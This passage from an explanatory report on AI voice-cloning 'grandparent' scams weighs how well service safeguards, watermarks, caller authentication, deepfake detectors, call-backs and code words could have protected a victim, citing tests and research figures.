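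A later test of Speechify found little improvement. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) reports that testers opened accounts with only an email address. The site now asked them to read a script aloud, but it did not check that they read the right words, and they could skip the step by uploading an audio file. The testers then used cloned voices to read out several scam messages. In one, a frightened grandchild reported a car accident and an arrest and asked for US$5,000 in bail. The cheapest plan with cloning cost US$19 a month.

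The Consumer Federation of America (2026) announced the complaint on 27 July, a few days before McCaw's call. It asks regulators to act against Speechify, so it is advocacy, but anyone with an account could repeat most of the test.

In April 2026 US Senator Margaret Wood Hassan sent letters to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She asked ElevenLabs how it confirmed consent, whether it blocked phrases common in scams, and how many users it had banned for fraud. ElevenLabs keeps a list of "no-go voices" that customers may not clone, but the list covers particular public figures, so it would not protect someone like Mike.

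Consumer Reports also wants services to block typical scam phrases. Such a filter might have missed McCaw's call, because the request for bail came from the supposed lawyer, whose part didn't need a cloned voice. A filter strict enough to block "I've been in an accident" would also hinder novelists and film-makers.

None of these checks applies to a scammer who runs the software on his own computer. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) points out that developers have released many trained models openly, which puts voice cloning within reach of any software engineer. Stricter services would still stop some unskilled criminals and make others work harder. They could have stopped McCaw's callers only if the callers had used a cloned voice and had no easy alternative to the service that refused them.

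### Watermarks

A watermark is a faint pattern that a cloning service adds to the audio it produces. People can't hear it, but the right software can detect it. It can also carry a short message, such as a code for the customer's account.

Recent watermarks survive most ordinary processing, but software that rebuilds the sound with a neural network can remove them. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* lists neural codecs and noise removal among the threats. A neural codec compresses speech and then reconstructs a version that sounds the same, but this version may not include the watermark, since nobody can hear it.

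*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) tested whether three kinds of watermark, including its own design, DeltaMark, could still be detected after the audio had passed through a codec called EnCodec four times.

| Watermark | Still detectable | Hidden message still readable |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaMark | 89.3% | 24.6% |
| AudioSeal | 11.2% | 0.6% |
| WavMark | None | None |

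Even DeltaMark usually lost its message. Investigators could often still have told that software produced the voice, but not which customer ordered it.

Scammers who run their own model can leave the watermark out, so a voice recorded without one could be cloned or real. A watermark helps during a call only if the listener's phone or phone company checks for it. It probably would not have warned McCaw. But if the callers had used a service that adds a watermark, and she had recorded the call, the recording could have provided the proof of cloning that her case lacks.

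### Caller authentication and spoofed numbers

Canadian phone companies check caller ID with a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The federal telecom regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), announced its introduction in CRTC's *Canadians to benefit from new caller ID technology to combat spoofed calls* (2021). The caller's phone company adds a digital signature to the call, and the company at the other end checks it. The signature also states how much the first company knows about the caller. A decision by the CRTC (2021) describes three levels:

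- **A:** the company knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number.
- **B:** the company knows the customer but can't confirm the right to the number.
- **C:** the company knows only where the call entered its network, as with many calls from abroad.

The system works only if both phone companies take part, and a call that fails the check may still go through, according to Rogers' *STIR/SHAKEN technology for authenticating callers*. It also requires the call to travel over internet protocol, so a call that passes through older equipment can lose its signature. In a later decision, the CRTC (2025) was still asking companies to report how many of their calls carried a signature and which of their connections with other companies could pass one on.

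Honest callers can get a low rating too. Under the 2021 rules, a small provider that got its numbers from another company could not sign calls itself. A larger company had to sign them later, without knowing the customer, and could not give them level A. A phone company that blocked every call below level A would also block some honest callers.

Canada also requires phone companies to block calls whose caller ID is obviously false, such as a number with too many digits. This rule does not stop a scammer who displays someone else's real number. On 28 July 2026, about two days before McCaw's call, Bell launched a tool meant to catch such calls. Bell Canada's *Bell first carrier in Canada to detect and protect against spoofed calls* (2026) describes it as an AI system that identifies and flags spoofed calls. CTV does not name McCaw's phone company.

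The signature verifies the phone number, not the voice. A scammer who buys a prepaid phone has a genuine number, so his calls could get level A even while he pretends to be someone else. An unfamiliar number is also not much of a warning in an emergency scam, because a man who has just crashed his car might borrow a phone.

If McCaw's callers had faked Mike's number, a warning on her screen could have helped, whether or not the voice was cloned. Caller authentication would not have flagged a call from a number of their own.

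### Automatic detectors

Software can also listen to a call and estimate whether the voice is synthetic. A typical detector gives each recording a score, with higher scores for speech that seems more real, and labels everything below a threshold as fake. *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech* (2025) sets out the two possible errors. For a threshold τ:

missed fakes = fakes that score above τ ÷ all fakes

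false alarms = real recordings that score below τ ÷ all real recordings

With a higher threshold, a detector catches more fakes but raises more false alarms. At one setting the miss rate and the false alarm rate are the same, and researchers call that value the equal error rate. A detector with an equal error rate of 5% misses 5 of every 100 fakes and wrongly flags 5 of every 100 real voices. Random guessing would have an equal error rate of 50%.

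#### Performance on phone calls and unfamiliar audio

Detectors do well on clean recordings that resemble their training data. Phone calls are harder because many clues lie in high frequencies that phone systems discard, as *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) explains. *SENTRY* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 1.25% on wideband recordings and 5.05% through a narrowband phone channel. The two tests used different speakers and voice generators, so the phone line may not account for the whole gap. The phone test also used fakes from 2019, which are much easier to recognise than current ones.

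Detection results also vary with the software that made the fake. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) describes a detector with an overall equal error rate of 8.52% on a newer collection. The rate was below 8% for most voice generators but above 20% for two, including YourTTS, a pre-trained cloning model.

*RTCFake* (2026) reports the worst figures. Xue, Yi and colleagues sent real and synthetic speech through seven apps, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram. They trained the same kind of detector on each of eight existing public collections, and some versions did no better than guessing. These versions also did badly on the original files, so the apps were only part of the problem. A version trained on the researchers' own original files had an equal error rate of 5.42% on similar files and 13.79% on speech that had gone through the apps.

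| Source | Audio | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| *SENTRY* | Wideband recordings | 1.25% |
| *SENTRY* | Speech through a narrowband phone channel | 5.05% |
| *Why Do You Say It Like That?* | Newer collection, all generators | 8.52% |
| *Why Do You Say It Like That?* | Newer collection, two hardest generators | Over 20% |
| Xue and colleagues | App calls, trained on public collections | 34.0% to 49.4% |
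| Xue and colleagues | App calls, trained on matching app audio | 6.8% |

The last row shows that suitable training can greatly reduce the errors. But a phone company can't train its detector on the cloning software that scammers will use next year.

The most realistic test used actual phone calls. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025), Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues at Microsoft had 80 people play genuine and fraudulent customers in conversations with call-centre agents, using ten voice generators and at least 16 types of phone. When set to wrongly flag 1% of real voices, their detector caught 88.2% of the fakes fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker.

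A detector for the public would ideally run on the phone, so that nobody has to send private calls to a company's servers. The detectors that cope best with unfamiliar audio tend to be large and slow, but this may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Delgado and colleagues also tested a model about a ninetieth of the size, and it caught 89.4% of the fakes fed directly into the phone. The larger model was much better at catching fakes played through a loudspeaker.

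#### Why most alarms would be false

A detector that wrongly flags only 1% of real voices would still produce mostly false alarms if it monitored every call. Suppose, for illustration, that one call in 10,000 uses a clone. Out of a million calls, 100 would be clones and 999,900 would be real voices. With Delgado and colleagues' better result:

- The detector would catch about 88 clones (88.2% of 100).
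- It would also flag 9,999 real voices (1% of 999,900).

The probability that a flagged call really is a clone would be

P(clone | alarm) = 88.2 ÷ (88.2 + 9,999) ≈ 0.009

More than 99% of the alarms would be false. Someone who gets five calls a day would see about 18 false alarms a year and get one cloned call every five or six years on average. Most people would learn to ignore the warnings long before a cloned call came. For even half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag no more than about one real voice in 11,000.

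The same detector would be far more useful on calls that were already suspicious. If the phone checked the voice only when a caller asked for bail money, and one in ten such callers used a clone, about 91% of the alarms would be correct. But a request for bail money over the phone is enough reason to hang up without analyzing the voice.

A detector could have made things worse for McCaw. If the caller was a human impostor, a perfect detector would have classified the voice as human, and she might have taken that as confirmation that it was Mike. If the voice was cloned, a good detector might have warned her, provided the caller spoke for long enough before the lawyer took over.

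### Phoning the relative back

Calling back on the person's usual number works whether the voice is a clone or an impostor's, because the scammers control only the call they made. They can imitate Mike's voice, but when McCaw dials his usual number, his phone rings. She doesn't have to judge the voice, which people do badly, or know anything about AI.

Phoning back also avoids the problem with false alarms that makes detectors so impractical. If the emergency is real, the listener has lost only a minute or two, so she can phone back after every urgent request for money, even if nearly all of them are honest.

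The fraud ended as soon as McCaw called Mike herself. Calling him before her first trip to the bank would have saved all $12,250, and calling between the two payments would have saved $6,250.

Callers have several ways to prevent a call-back:

- **Keeping the listener busy.** The man who called Del Mastro, the California mother, asked whether anyone was with her, told her not to speak and kept her busy for five hours, as Arshad reports.
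- **Asking for secrecy.** A Consumer Reports member in Massachusetts said a supposed nephew had pleaded with him not to call the nephew's father. The member had spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence, and still fell for it.
- **Offering another number.** A supposed lawyer can give out a phone number that leads to an accomplice. The listener should use a number she already had, or look one up herself.
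- **Holding the line open.** On some landlines the connection lasts for a short while after only one person hangs up, so a caller can stay on and pretend to answer the next call. Using a different phone avoids this.
- **Explaining why the relative won't answer.** The caller can say that the police took his phone or that it broke in the crash.

A more skilled criminal could take over the relative's number by tricking the phone company into moving it to another SIM card. That takes a lot of work for a few thousand dollars, and the relative would probably notice that his phone had stopped working.

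The most likely problem is that the relative is at work or asleep and doesn't pick up. The listener can then call the relative's partner, a colleague or another family member, or the police station where the relative is supposed to be. Another Consumer Reports member heard what seemed to be her daughter crying hysterically, then checked a location-sharing app and saw that her daughter was at home. A grandfather in Minnesota was about to send money when he reasoned that his grandson's mother would have called him if the story were true.

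None of this helps a listener who feels no doubt. When a woman in New York went to her bank to withdraw US$5,000, the teller told her it was a scam. She said she didn't believe it because she was sure the voice was her grandson's. McCaw had no doubt either, so she would not have checked her call if she checked only suspicious ones. A call-back is therefore more useful as a habit for every urgent request than as a response to suspicion.

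### Code words and personal questions

A code word guards against both a voice clone and a human impostor, because the word isn't in any recording of the relative and the impostor doesn't know it. Hyun, the marketing professor, says only the two people concerned should know the word, and CP24 gives similar advice in its report on McCaw.

Checking a caller with a code word takes more steps than calling back. The family has to agree on the word in advance, both people have to remember it, and the listener has to think to ask for it and refuse if the answer is wrong. The last step may be the hardest. A caller who says he has hit his head has a good excuse for forgetting a word, and a sister who believes him will feel cruel for insisting.

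A real relative may forget a code word that the family chose two years ago and never used, especially just after a crash. A wrong answer should therefore lead to a call-back, so that a relative who needs help still gets it. Families should also agree on the word in person, since some scammers read their victims' email.

A personal question needs no preparation, but the answer may be easy to find on social media, where people post about their pets, schools, birthdays and holidays. "What did you bring to dinner last Sunday?" is safer than "What was our first dog called?", unless someone posted a photograph of the meal. A caller can also guess the answer, or avoid the question by crying and handing the phone to the lawyer.

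Sometimes the caller fails such a test before anyone asks a question. A caller in New York said, "Hi Gramma, this is Mac", and claimed to have broken his nose in an accident in New Jersey. The woman thought he sounded exactly like her grandson, but Mac calls her "Gramma Beth" and had no reason to be in New Jersey. A correct nickname proves little, however, since the caller in the Montreal case knew the right name, "nonna".

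Asking to hear the relative speak is a poor test. When a Consumer Reports member in Indiana told a caller that he had heard of such scams, the caller offered to put "Nate" on for a few words. Nate has an unusual voice, but the one on the phone sounded just like him, and the member was almost convinced.

| Check | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Call-back | A number the listener already has | The relative doesn't answer, or the callers keep her on the line |
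| Code word | A word that both people remember | She doesn't ask, or accepts an excuse |
| Personal question | A fact that is not online | The caller guesses or avoids answering |
| Location app | A relative who shares his location | The caller says he lost his phone |

All four checks work equally well against clones and human impostors. A code word could have stopped McCaw's callers, but she would have had to ask for it during a conversation about an injured brother, perhaps before the lawyer took over. A call-back would have been easier because she left the phone to go to the bank, unless the callers stayed on the line with her. CTV doesn't say whether they did.

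The evidence for these checks consists of expert opinion and individual stories. Hyun, CTV and the police in Toronto and Winnipeg recommend one or more of them without citing a trial. The reasoning behind call-backs is strong, so a trial would mostly show how often people remember to make them. Code words need testing more, because nobody can predict by reasoning alone how many families will still know theirs after a year. Researchers could find out without frightening anyone by asking family members separately what their word is.

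The stories come from people who chose to write to Consumer Reports, and those who avoided paying may have been more willing to write. The stories show how a check can work or fail, but not how often either happens. They also don't show that any of the callers used AI.

### Keeping a voice offline

Some people try to protect themselves by removing recordings of their voice from the internet. This can prevent cloning only if they remove nearly all of them, because the software needs very little speech. Speechify accepts clips of 5 to 60 seconds, so someone who deleted 19 of 20 short videos could still leave enough speech online.

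Many recordings are also outside the person's control. A friend's wedding video, an employer's webinar or a local news interview may stay online for years. A scammer can phone the person and record the answers to a few harmless questions, or copy the person's voicemail greeting. Replacing the greeting with the phone company's standard one is free but removes only one source.

The advice is also awkward because it can protect the person who gets the call only if other people keep their voices private. McCaw could have deleted every recording of herself without making Mike's voice any harder to clone. She would have had to persuade him, and anyone else whose voice she might trust, to delete recordings of themselves.

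Making social media accounts private is more useful than deleting videos, because it also hides names, family relationships and travel plans. An impostor needs those details just as much without a cloned voice. If McCaw's callers learned Mike's name from a public profile, a private one might have forced them to guess it. They could still have asked "Do you know who this is?", as Neil's caller did, and waited for McCaw to supply the name.
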